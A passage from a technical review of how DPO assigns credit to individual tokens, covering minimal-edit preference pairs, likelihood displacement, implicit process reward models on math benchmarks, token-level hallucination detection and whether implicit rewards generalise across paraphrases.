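Gu and colleagues' results suggest that some generalisation happens. Ordinary DPO, without a mask, raised their model's share of correct sentences from 49.2% to 68.4% on test questions whose topics did not appear in training, so the model can't have learned those answers one fact at a time. Incorrect sentences fell from 476 to 206, while correct ones stayed almost level, going from 461 to about 447. We would expect this if the model had learned to leave out doubtful claims, although a general shift toward shorter answers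 could contribute. The gain looks smaller under FActScore, a measure that played no part in choosing the training pairs, with factual precision rising from 19.4% to 23.4%.

Generalisation doesn't remove all the damage from the wrong pushes. Dutulescu and colleagues compared the gradient of each rejected token with the gradients of chosen responses, and reduced the penalty on tokens whose suppression would make the chosen text less likely. This raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 41.0 to 42.0. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse, so it matters which tokens get the smaller penalty. The benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, so they provide little evidence about long factual answers.

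### Pairs that differ in one place

A developer can avoid most of the wrong updates to tokens by building pairs that differ only in the error. In a minimal-edit pair such as "It landed in 1969." and "It landed in 1968.", the tokens before the year have the same contexts in both responses, so their gradients are identical and cancel exactly.

At the year, the gradient that makes 1969 more likely adds 1 to the output score of 1969 and subtracts each token's current probability from that token's score. The gradient that makes 1968 less likely subtracts 1 from the score of 1968 and adds the same probabilities back. The probabilities cancel, leaving +1 for 1969, −1 for 1968 and 0 for every other token. The label still applies to the whole response, but the data now show that it refers to the year.

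After the year, the words are the same but their contexts differ, so the cancellation is no longer exact. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) analyse a simplified model in which matching positions share their output scores. They assume that the model gives the later words at least as high a probability after the chosen token as after the rejected one. Say the full stop has a probability of 0.95 after "1969" and 0.90 after "1968". The chosen response then raises the full stop's score by 0.05 and the rejected response lowers it by 0.10, for a net change of −0.05. Under these assumptions, they prove that in the chosen response, the tokens before the edit keep the same probability, the edited token becomes more likely, and the shared tokens after it become less likely.

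They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with pairs that gave the right and wrong sentiment of a tweet. When each response was a single word, the chosen one gained probability. When both responses continued with "sentiment", the chosen one lost probability, and it lost more when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". In a longer template, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical. The results fit the theorem, except that the chosen response lost probability in the experiments with extra words even though the team's condition for that loss was not met. The team suggests that its one-step approximation may be too loose.

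For factual text, the harder problem is that later words may depend on the edited one. Suppose the chosen response reads "Valentina Tereshkova was born in 1937 and was 26 when she flew in space", and the rejected response gives her birth year as 1934. Her age is correct in both, but DPO lowers the probability of "26" after "1934", where it no longer fits. If the editor changes the age to 29 to keep the sentence consistent, one mistake produces two edits, and the label doesn't indicate which edit made the other necessary.

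In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this on a larger scale by having each model rewrite good answers to include specific kinds of error. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama-3-8B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 36.2% to 55.0%, compared with 38.9% after training on ordinary pairs. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the gain was only one point, and Llama's score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 68.5% to 62.9%. Rao and colleagues trained with KTO, a relative of DPO that does not need matched pairs, and their rewrites could change an answer in more than one place. The results support deliberately adding errors to the data but don't test the cancellation described above.

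### Why good answers become less likely

Drops in probability like the one in the tweet experiment are common. During DPO, the likelihood of the chosen response often falls, while that of the rejected response falls further. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports figures for Pythia-410M, a small open model, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. The log-likelihood of rejected responses fell by 26.35 and that of chosen ones by 11.90, making the chosen responses roughly 150,000 times less likely. The margin still grew by 14.45, so the DPO loss decreased.

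In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues argue that this should happen. If we sample tokens from the reference model, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities differ and is never negative. Suppose the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The logs of the two ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, with an average of −0.22. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In that case, the chosen responses are typical of what the reference model writes, so their average log-ratio must fall as training moves the model away.

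This explanation fits an experiment in the same paper, in which chosen responses kept a positive implicit reward when DPO started from a model without such fine-tuning. But it can't be the only cause, because *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which calls the effect likelihood displacement, also reports it in models that had skipped the fine-tuning. One prompt and two one-word answers were enough to produce it. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and made "Yes" more likely.

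A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Whatever the two vectors share cancels, presumably including their negative meaning, and what remains may point toward "Yes". The same cancellation makes minimal-edit pairs informative because it isolates the difference between the two responses, but it also means that DPO doesn't reinforce what both got right.

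For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. They add up the states over each response, take the inner product of the two totals, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's total. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from a public preference dataset. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits between the two responses, which Pal and colleagues had earlier proposed as a cause, did not predict the fall. However, the dataset draws its responses from several different models, so it probably contains few true minimal-edit pairs, and the experiment doesn't settle the risk for those pairs.

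Likelihoods can also fall when training pushes down a token that is already rare. Lowering one token's probability raises the scores of the others in proportion to their own probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. The table shows one large step against a rejected token with a probability of 0.01.

| Candidate next token | Before | After | Token log-ratio at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
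| Most likely token | 0.900 | 0.956 | +0.006 |
| Token in neither response | 0.090 | 0.043 | −0.075 |
| Rejected token | 0.010 | 0.002 | −0.183 |

The middle token loses more than half its probability, even though no label applied to it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and uses it to explain why chosen responses lose probability late in training, when rejected responses are already very unlikely. In the Pythia experiment, the log-likelihood of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85, while the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses both fell.

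The fall that Rafailov and colleagues derive is compatible with reading token log-ratios as credit. In the earlier example where the reward counts right claims, a right claim scored +0.38 and a wrong one −0.62, so the average claim scored −0.12 even under the best possible model. But squeezing and displacement can give a correct token a negative score unrelated to its effect on the reward. A reader who treats every negative score as a fault could mark most of a good answer as wrong.

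Comparing two candidate tokens after the same text is safer, because any equal shift in both cancels out. But the tokens in the table did not shift equally. If the most likely token were a popular misconception and the middle one the right answer, the misconception would have the higher log-ratio, even though the labels included no comparison of the two.

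## Do the token scores point at the errors?

Squeezing and displacement can give correct tokens negative scores, but these distortions might be small compared with the effect of real errors. To test this, researchers have to score text whose errors are already known. The evidence so far ranges from single examples with tokens coloured by score to mathematical benchmarks with expert labels, and little of it concerns factual claims.

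### Two coloured examples

The best-known example is a summary of a Reddit post by a job applicant who was offered 38k for an entry-level job. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on a public set of post summaries. They took a correct summary of this post and introduced two errors, changing the offer to "250k" and the job to a "management position". They coloured every token in both versions by its log-ratio. By their account, the colours highlight both errors, while the remaining tokens have similar values in the two versions.

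In the earlier example with an all-or-nothing reward, a second error scored zero because the first had already ruined the response. Here the second error, "management position", stood out even after the false salary, as one would expect from a reward that counts errors. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a promising sign of "stitching", in which a model combines what it learned from separate examples to judge a text unlike any of them.

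The paper calls this an early sign that needs a larger study. A few summaries coloured by token score can't show how often the method works. The errors are also easy to detect. An offer of 250k contradicts the salary range in the same sentence, and the prompt contains the original post. By contrast, a false date in a biography contradicts only what the model may have learned in training.

How unlikely a token is may also confound the scores. The reference model would probably give "250k" a very low probability, and squeezing lowers the log-ratios of unlikely tokens whether they are true or false. One could test this by planting a correct but unusual phrase, such as "was offered the bottom of that range". If its tokens scored as low as "250k", the colours would be marking unlikely tokens rather than errors.

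A wrong token can also get a high score, as in an example from database queries. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten open models to translate questions into SQL, a database query language. They sampled queries from each model, ran them, and paired queries that returned the right result with ones that didn't. When the responses contained only the query, DPO made six of the ten models less accurate. In one faulty query, a wrong token that never occurred in the training data had an exceptionally high log-ratio.

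That token was part of a wider failure. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model the team examined most closely, the share of queries the database could not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6% during DPO. The average implicit reward of the model's own queries kept rising while their accuracy fell. When the team added written reasoning before each query, DPO raised accuracy from 57.4% to 61.9%, and the implicit reward levelled off when accuracy did. The reasoning lengthened the reference answers from about 44 tokens to about 404, so each label covered roughly nine times as much text. Longer responses evidently don't always make a response-level label less useful.

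Who wrote the text may help explain why the salary and SQL examples differ. Researchers planted the false salary, but the DPO-trained model wrote the faulty query, and a model tends to write the tokens that training has made more likely. In the earlier two-token example, training changed the probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. The average log-ratio was −0.22 over tokens the reference model would write, but it is +0.19 over tokens the trained model would write. An error in the trained model's own output may therefore have a high score.

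Rafailov and colleagues read a log-ratio as a reward, while Ji and Wan look for errors among tokens with unusually high log-ratios. These views may be compatible, because a low score could mark an error in text from another source, while a high score could mark an error the trained model tends to make itself. A localization test therefore has to report which model wrote the responses. Later methods such as TIS-DPO and T-REG come with pictures of token weights, but selected examples don't give an error rate, so they leave open whether the weights point at errors.

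### Ranking solutions to mathematical problems

Mathematics allows larger experiments because a computer can check final answers and experts can mark wrong steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan and colleagues) trains an implicit process reward model without step labels. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

They took 33,000 math problems, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. For the DPO version, they paired right solutions with wrong ones and set β to 0.05. They then tested the scores with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N solutions to a new problem and the scorer picks one. Each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step.

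In the test, three models of different strength wrote solutions to 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Without a scorer, the models averaged 39.1% accuracy. When the DPO-trained scorer was used to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions, accuracy averaged 50.4% across the three settings. Yuan and colleagues also reimplemented Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by checking the final answers of sampled continuations. Its scorer, built from the same training problems as the DPO scorer, reached 47.8% but took many times more computation to prepare and train.

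Yuan and colleagues then trained their implicit model a second time, on Math-Shepherd's step labels, but this brought no gain. Across the nine test conditions, the individual results average 50.1% with the extra labels and 50.4% without them, though the paper's table gives averages of 49.2% and 49.3%. Math-Shepherd derives its step labels from final answers, so they contain no independent judgment about where the reasoning went wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that response-level labels already contain everything that step labels could add. Yuan and colleagues also warn against concluding that step labels are generally unhelpful, because the labels they used were noisy and their training method may not have been the best one.

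A scorer can also rank solutions well without locating any errors. Suppose an incorrect solution goes wrong at step 3 but gets its lowest score, −0.4, at step 6, while the lowest score in a correct solution is −0.1. Ranking by lowest score selects the correct solution, which counts as a success in best-of-N, even though the lowest score in the incorrect solution is three steps after the error.

In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an average of 45.8% by scoring solutions with its own probabilities, without the special training. That was 6.7 percentage points better than using no scorer, while the DPO-trained scorer gained 11.3 points. Meta had already trained Llama on preferences, so it isn't a completely naive baseline. Still, much of the ranking ability came from general estimates of which solutions are likely.

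A model that scores solutions well does not necessarily write good ones. DPO training made the scorer better at choosing among other models' solutions, but afterward it solved only 25.8% of the test problems itself, down from 45.2%. This may be a large-scale example of claim (b) holding without claim (c). But best-of-N does not establish (b), so the result shows only that useful scores can coexist with poor output.

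Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, cut responses off halfway and tested whether reward models' scores at that point already favoured the better response. He trained the models on 90% of a set of 80,000 general preference pairs and held out the rest for testing. With Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary explicit reward model picked the better response 51.1% of the time at the midpoint, close to chance, and 92.6% of the time at the end. The implicit DPO reward picked it 79.8% of the time at the midpoint and 84.4% at the end.

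So the running total is clearly informative. An explicit reward model learns to give a score only at the final token, whereas the implicit reward is a sum over tokens and can build up along the way. But the better of two responses is often better from its opening onward, perhaps because of its tone or structure. A scorer could use such general qualities to identify the better response at the midpoint without detecting a single wrong token.

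### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests localization more directly. Experts marked the earliest wrong step in each mathematical solution or confirmed that every step was correct, and a scorer must match their label. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with errors and the accuracy on solutions without them. A scorer that never reports an error is right about every correct solution but gets an F1 of zero. For models that output a continuous score, a threshold determines which steps count as wrong.

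In theory, implicit credit should suit this benchmark, where the task is to find the first error in a solution. A label based on the final answer resembles the all-or-nothing reward, which penalises only that error. The resemblance is imperfect because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer, and the label then provides no reason to penalise that step.

The table lists F1 scores averaged over the benchmark's four problem sets. Nikulkov gives the scores for the Llama implicit model and the 72-billion-parameter model. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives the scores for Math-Shepherd and for a model trained on PRM800K, a public set of human step labels. EurusPRM, a released model that uses the implicit reward, appears in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025),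 which introduced the two strongest models in the table.

| Model | Labels used in training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1, 7B | Final answers | 31.2 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Step labels estimated by sampling | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B implicit model, DPO | Final answers | 43.2 |
| uPRM, 7B | None | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step labels | 73.5 |
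| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step labels | 78.3 |

The DPO-trained model beats Math-Shepherd by nearly 12 points without any step labels, which is consistent with its better results in best-of-N sampling. It clearly finds some errors, but it scores 13 points below the model trained on human step labels and 30 points below the best 7B model in the table. Good step labels appear to provide information about where errors occur that the DPO-trained model hasn't learned from final answers.

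It is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the labels, because the models don't share a starting point. The three strongest build on Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba trained specifically for mathematics, while the implicit model builds on a general-purpose Llama. The result for uPRM suggests that the starting point matters a lot. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained it without labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by distilling that model's own judgments. Its scores on the four sets, as listed in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), average 48.4, which is better than the implicit Llama model. EurusPRM's low score also shows that results for implicit models can vary by 12 points. A clean comparison would train the same model on the same solutions with and without step labels.

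The gap widens as problems get harder. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the implicit DPO model scores 72.1 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 82.4. On Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad-level problems, the scores are 26.7 and 66.3.

The theory section's point about errors that the reference model makes nearly every time doesn't explain this well. At β = 0.05, if a right answer is worth 1, a fatal error that the reference model makes 99% of the time would still have an ideal score of −0.77. A shortage of training signal seems more likely. When all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong, there is no right one to pair them with, so DPO learns nothing from that problem. The base model may also be too weak at mathematics to recognise subtle errors, whatever the labels.

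Comparing EurusPRM with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also confirms that how well a model ranks solutions is a poor guide to how well it locates errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that their average accuracies in choosing the best of eight solutions are 61.6% and 67.6%, six points apart. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate errors, they are about 42 points apart. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's ProcessBench score of 73.5 agrees with *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which reports a score of 75.0 for its own 7B model and a lead of 1.5 points.

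Final-answer labels give somewhat better results when the loss also encourages consistent scores throughout a response. Nikulkov added two terms to the loss of an explicit reward model. One pulls each intermediate score toward the final score, and the other pulls neighbouring scores together. This model reached an average F1 of 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the implicit DPO model built on the same Llama base. The small difference suggests that the implicit parametrisation isn't the main obstacle, and that both methods may lack information about where errors occur.

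*PRMBench* (2025) would be a harder test for implicit scores because it covers more than wrong answers. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) describes the benchmark as having 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels, with categories that include redundant steps and circular logic. People score 83.8 overall, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 65.5. A redundant step usually leaves the final answer unchanged, so even a perfect advantage for final-answer correctness should give that step a score near zero. Nikulkov's comparison of implicit and step-labelled models uses only ProcessBench, so it doesn't test this prediction.

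### Scoring a test on factual errors

For factual text, a localization test needs responses in which annotators have marked the false spans, the runs of words that make a false claim. One then flags every token whose log-ratio falls below a threshold and compares the flagged tokens with the marked spans. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang et al., 2026) defines the usual measures. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that lie in a marked span, recall is the share of marked tokens that the method flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

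Suppose a response has 200 tokens, ten of them in false spans, and a method flags eight of these along with 19 correct tokens. Recall is 80%, but precision is only 30%, and F1 is 43%. Because errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber the errors found even when the method flags only a small share of the correct tokens.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false token has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are, so a useful test would also report precision.

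These measures can penalize a token score even when it is a correct advantage. Suppose a biography's subject was born in Lima, and the reference model is equally likely to write "Lima" or "Buenos" as the next token. After "Buenos" it almost always writes "Aires". With β at 1 and a reward of 1 for the right birthplace, "Buenos" scores −0.62, like a wrong claim under the earlier counting rule. "Aires" scores zero because it doesn't change the expected reward, but an annotator would mark both words as false.

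The effect is larger for longer spans. If each false span has seven tokens and an ideal advantage flags only the first, precision is 100%, recall is 14% and F1 is 25%. If the other six tokens tie with the correct ones, AUROC is only about 0.57, barely better than chance.

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) found a similar pattern with much simpler signals. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with labels on hallucinated tokens, meaning those in false or unsupported statements. They analyzed four open models, with 1,395 to 1,953 hallucinated spans per model and a median span length of six to eight tokens. The signals were properties of the models' output scores, such as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

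Entropy and perplexity, a related measure of uncertainty, detected the first token of a hallucinated span with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the span, AUROC was only slightly above 0.5, whichever signal was used. This is probably because, as with "Buenos Aires", the choice that leads to the error comes at the start and the rest follows almost automatically. But first-token detection varied widely between responses, so the average overstates how reliable it is for a single answer.

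A test of DPO scores should therefore report the first token of each false span separately, or take the lowest score in the span. It should also check later tokens, because the first may not contain the error. If the right birthplace is New York and the response gives New Orleans, the first token is the same and the value falls at the second. In the earlier example of "She was born on", some of the blame belongs to words before the false span, so an evaluator could count low scores just before a span separately instead of treating them all as false alarms.

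Min, Pang and colleagues trained dedicated detectors, mainly on mathematical errors, and like Snel and Oh they did not use DPO log-ratios. None of the work on DPO scores described above measures token precision, recall or AUROC on labelled factual spans. It is uncertain whether anyone has published such a test, so claim (b) lacks direct support for the text that matters most in the dispute over factuality.

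The two detection studies do provide baselines. Min, Pang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on token labels from other language models and compared the trained models' flags with annotations by GPT-5 and o3. On solutions with errors from the MATH test set, this training raised the F1 of the smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 9.9 to 63.6, and that of the 8-billion-parameter model from 49.5 to 64.6. Even a very small model can therefore learn a good deal about where errors are from labels that mark them directly, at least in mathematics.

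The entropy result is the more demanding baseline for DPO, because entropy requires no preference data or second model. If token log-ratios detect first tokens with an AUROC of 0.8, they may only be marking places where the model was unsure. Entropy has the same value whether the model then guesses right or wrong, while an advantage should be higher for the right guess. The most useful comparison is therefore between right and wrong tokens at positions where the reference model was equally uncertain, such as true and false birth years it considered equally likely.

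## Does the implicit reward track truth or wording?

A score that tracks truth shouldn't change much when someone rewords a statement without changing its meaning. For example, "It landed in 1969" and "The landing took place in 1969" should get similar scores. Researchers have tested something close to this by checking how well the implicit reward ranks whole responses that differ from the training data in topic or wording. They compare its accuracy with that of an explicit reward model. Accuracy here is the share of new pairs in which the better response gets the higher score, and random guessing would achieve 50%.

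### Responses from unfamiliar sources

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model from three open language models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Each training run used one of three preference datasets. Humans chose between chatbot replies in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and GPT-4 made the choices in UltraFeedback. They then tested every model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on pairs from five other sources.

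On data from the same source as their training data, the implicit and explicit reward models were about equally accurate, averaging 76.7% and 76.6% over the nine combinations of language model and training set. On the other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in all nine combinations, averaging 66.3% against 63.5% for the implicit one. It also did better when only the prompts or only the responses changed.

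The explicit reward usually scores higher than the implicit one, but the gap is small and sometimes reverses. On RewardBench, a public collection of tests for reward models, Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena scored 60.1% with the implicit reward and 56.3% with the explicit one. When the model was trained on either of the other datasets, the implicit reward trailed by about six points or more.

A model can also improve less when it is trained with a less accurate scorer. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B, using each reward to choose the winners among newly written responses. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

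On *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama model averages 55.4, compared with 61.9 and 70.0 for two explicit reward models. The three start from different language models, so the gap may not come from how the reward is computed.

### Two rewards from one network

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed that ambiguity in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both kinds of reward model from the same network, on the same pairs and with the same loss, so only the way of computing the reward differed.

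An explicit reward model computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden representation $h$, the network's internal state at the end of the response. An implicit reward model instead adds up the token log-ratios.

To see how each kind generalises, Razin and colleagues asked how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other response. They assumed that the step leaves the hidden representations unchanged. For the explicit model, the change is

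$$\Delta r_{\text{new}} = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\text{new}},\, h_w - h_l \rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, $g$ is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which measures how far two lists of numbers point the same way. The new response gains reward if its representation is more like that of the chosen response $h_w$ than that of the rejected response $h_l$. Its exact words matter only through the representation.

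For the implicit model, the change also depends on whether the new response uses the same tokens as the training pair. Suppose the model's next word is "yes" with probability 0.5, "certainly" with probability 0.4 and some third word with probability 0.1. A small step that raises the log-probability of "yes" by 0.42 units lowers that of "certainly" by 0.48 units, because the probabilities at each position must sum to 1. Training on a chosen response can therefore lower the reward of a synonym.

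The main theorem adds the assumptions that every training response is a single token and that both models can fit the training pairs. Under these conditions, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of tokens absent from the training responses is exactly 50%. In the minimal-edit Apollo pair, for example, training the model to prefer "1969" to "1968" changes only those two tokens' output scores. Any two unseen tokens then have equal log-ratios after the same prompt, so they get equal implicit rewards, and a tie counts as half right. An explicit model can still rank the two tokens correctly if the network's representations separate good answers from bad ones.

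Real training changes the representations too, and most words in a long response appear somewhere in the training data. The theorem also covers unseen responses rather than unseen prompts. According to Razin and colleagues, Im and Li proved under similar conditions that an implicit model can generalise well to new prompts when the possible responses stay the same.

### Paraphrases and translations

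The experiments dropped these assumptions and trained the whole network. In a small controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Chosen responses agreed, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and rejected responses disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. When paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope" replaced them, the explicit model's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit model's fell to about 2%.

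A score of 2% is far below chance and means the implicit reward was higher for the wrong paraphrase almost every time. The wording may explain part of this. Two of the four rejected training responses began with "My", as did both agreeing paraphrases, whereas the disagreeing ones began with "I". If training made "My" an unlikely opening, the agreeing paraphrases would lose reward at the first word. This would be a real case of the pattern in Model B, which put the whole penalty for a wrong date on "It". The result supports the claim that the implicit reward depends on particular tokens, but different paraphrases might have given a much less extreme score.

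A more realistic test used 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback and six language models with one to eight billion parameters. GPT-4.1 rewrote the test responses with as little word overlap as possible, or translated them into French or Spanish. Razin and colleagues checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and judged 39 valid. The table shows the average accuracy on these responses and on mathematics and code, which the training set did not target.

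| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit model is more accurate than the implicit model on all three reworded sets of UltraFeedback responses, and Razin and colleagues conclude from this that implicit models are less robust to changes of wording. But the explicit model was already 10.6 points ahead on the original wording. Paraphrasing lowered both models' accuracy by between six and seven points, while translation lowered the explicit model's by about ten points and the implicit model's by only about three. The results therefore don't show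 that rewording hurts the implicit model more.

To fit the numbers to their theory, the team argues that even the original test responses count as a change of wording, because they are similar in meaning to the training responses but use different words. That is reasonable, though it makes the theory harder to test with these data. The small loss from translation is puzzling if the reward depends on exact words. One possible reason is that French words, unlike English synonyms, don't compete with the original English words for the same positions. Translation also preserves names, numbers and layout, which could carry some of the signal.

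The contrast is much sharper in mathematics. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both kinds of model scored about 97% on held-out pairs from the same set. On the mathematics pairs from RewardBench, the explicit model scored 98.8% and the implicit one 51.5%, close to guessing. Models this small are unlikely to have learned to check mathematics almost perfectly from 1,000 examples. The two datasets may share some difference in style between right and wrong solutions that only the explicit model carried over. In that case, the result would be good evidence about how well each model generalises, but weak evidence about whether its reward tracks truth.

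The implicit model did better on some unfamiliar tasks. After training on UltraFeedback, it led by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics and by nearly eight points on code. After training on RewardMATH, it led on code by 74.0% to 60.4%. Razin and colleagues leave explaining these results to future work.

The two teams also got different results on familiar data. On UltraFeedback's original wording, Lin and colleagues found a gap of less than three points for every model, while Razin and colleagues found one of more than ten. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, while Razin and colleagues used 2,000, and a larger set contains more ways of wording a good answer.

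### Rival explanations

DPO trains one model both to write answers and to judge them, and writing a good answer is often harder than recognising one. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* offers this as an intuitive reason why implicit rewards generalise poorly, but Razin and colleagues reject that explanation with a proof and an experiment.

The proof uses the fact that the implicit reward measures changes in probability. A model can rank right answers above wrong ones by a margin of δ while multiplying the total probability of right answers by at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$, which is about 20 when δ/β is 3. A right answer that starts at one in a billion can therefore get a clearly higher reward and still be far too unlikely for the model to write in practice.

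One experiment tested whether a model could recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard. On new networks, the implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. When asked to write a route, the implicit model didn't produce a single valid one. The maths scorer that got worse at solving problems showed a similar gap between scoring answers and producing them.

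Razin and colleagues tested two other possible explanations, the reference model and the use of representations from the middle of a response. The pattern of results stayed the same when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward or averaged the explicit reward over every position. They also asked a language model whether a response was correct and used its probability of answering "Yes" as the reward. This scored 66.7% on the paraphrases, close to the ordinary explicit model. Evidently, token probabilities can give a fairly robust reward if they are the probabilities of a verdict on the response rather than of the response's own words.

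*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* partly agrees with this diagnosis, but also attributes the problem to how DPO optimises token probabilities. It argues that this makes learning inefficient because vocabularies are large and most tokens are rare. It proposes dropping the log-softmax, the step that makes tokens compete for a fixed total of probability.

### What a date needs

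Dependence on particular tokens could be a problem for factual text such as biographies. Suppose a rejected response says Valentina Tereshkova was born in 1934, when the correct year is 1937. Training could teach the model that "1934" is wrong after Tereshkova's name, which is useful but narrow. It could also make "1934" less likely in birth dates generally, which would penalise the true statement that Yuri Gagarin was born in 1934. Neither lesson would help the model recognise an unsupported birth year for a third cosmonaut, because that requires generalising from one invented date to another.

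None of the experiments above directly tests whether the implicit reward tracks truth or wording. UltraFeedback's labels reflect GPT-4's overall preferences, so a response may win because it is clearer or more complete. If a model does poorly on paraphrases of such responses, it may have learned little about truth, but it may also have failed to recognize their tone.

Judging facts also requires some sensitivity to wording. "It landed in 1969" and "It landed in 1968" differ by one token, and their hidden representations may be very similar. A reward model that relies on overall similarity could give the two sentences nearly the same score, whereas an implicit reward can assign a large penalty to the token for the wrong year. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests reward models on subtle differences in content and on style, offers some support for this possibility. It finds that DPO models are more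 accurate than explicit reward models trained on the same preference data. A reward can therefore generalise poorly to paraphrases of a familiar claim and still detect a small change in its content.

### Reasoning and final answers

More direct evidence about where credit falls comes from models that write out their reasoning about an image before answering. Such a model might describe a dog that isn't in the image while reasoning, then mention it again in the answer. In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained one of these models with OPA-DPO, a response-level form of DPO for vision models, and tracked the reasoning and the answer separately. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model, grew faster on the answer than on the reasoning.

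A model trained on pairs with identical reasoning but different answers mentioned non-existent objects about as often as one trained on full responses, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the answers. DPO gives every token in a response the same multiplier, so the imbalance between answers and reasoning must come from the data or the network.

Uneven credit can be correct, because an ideal advantage is also uneven, as in the "Buenos Aires" example. But Kong and colleagues found that answers contained no invented objects when the reasoning contained none. If the errors begin in the reasoning, much of the penalty belongs there, and a model that concentrates it on the answer assigns it too late. The answer should still get some of the credit, since a model can leave out an object it invented in the reasoning. The evidence is also limited to training curves for a single DPO method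 and doesn't compare token scores with marked errors.

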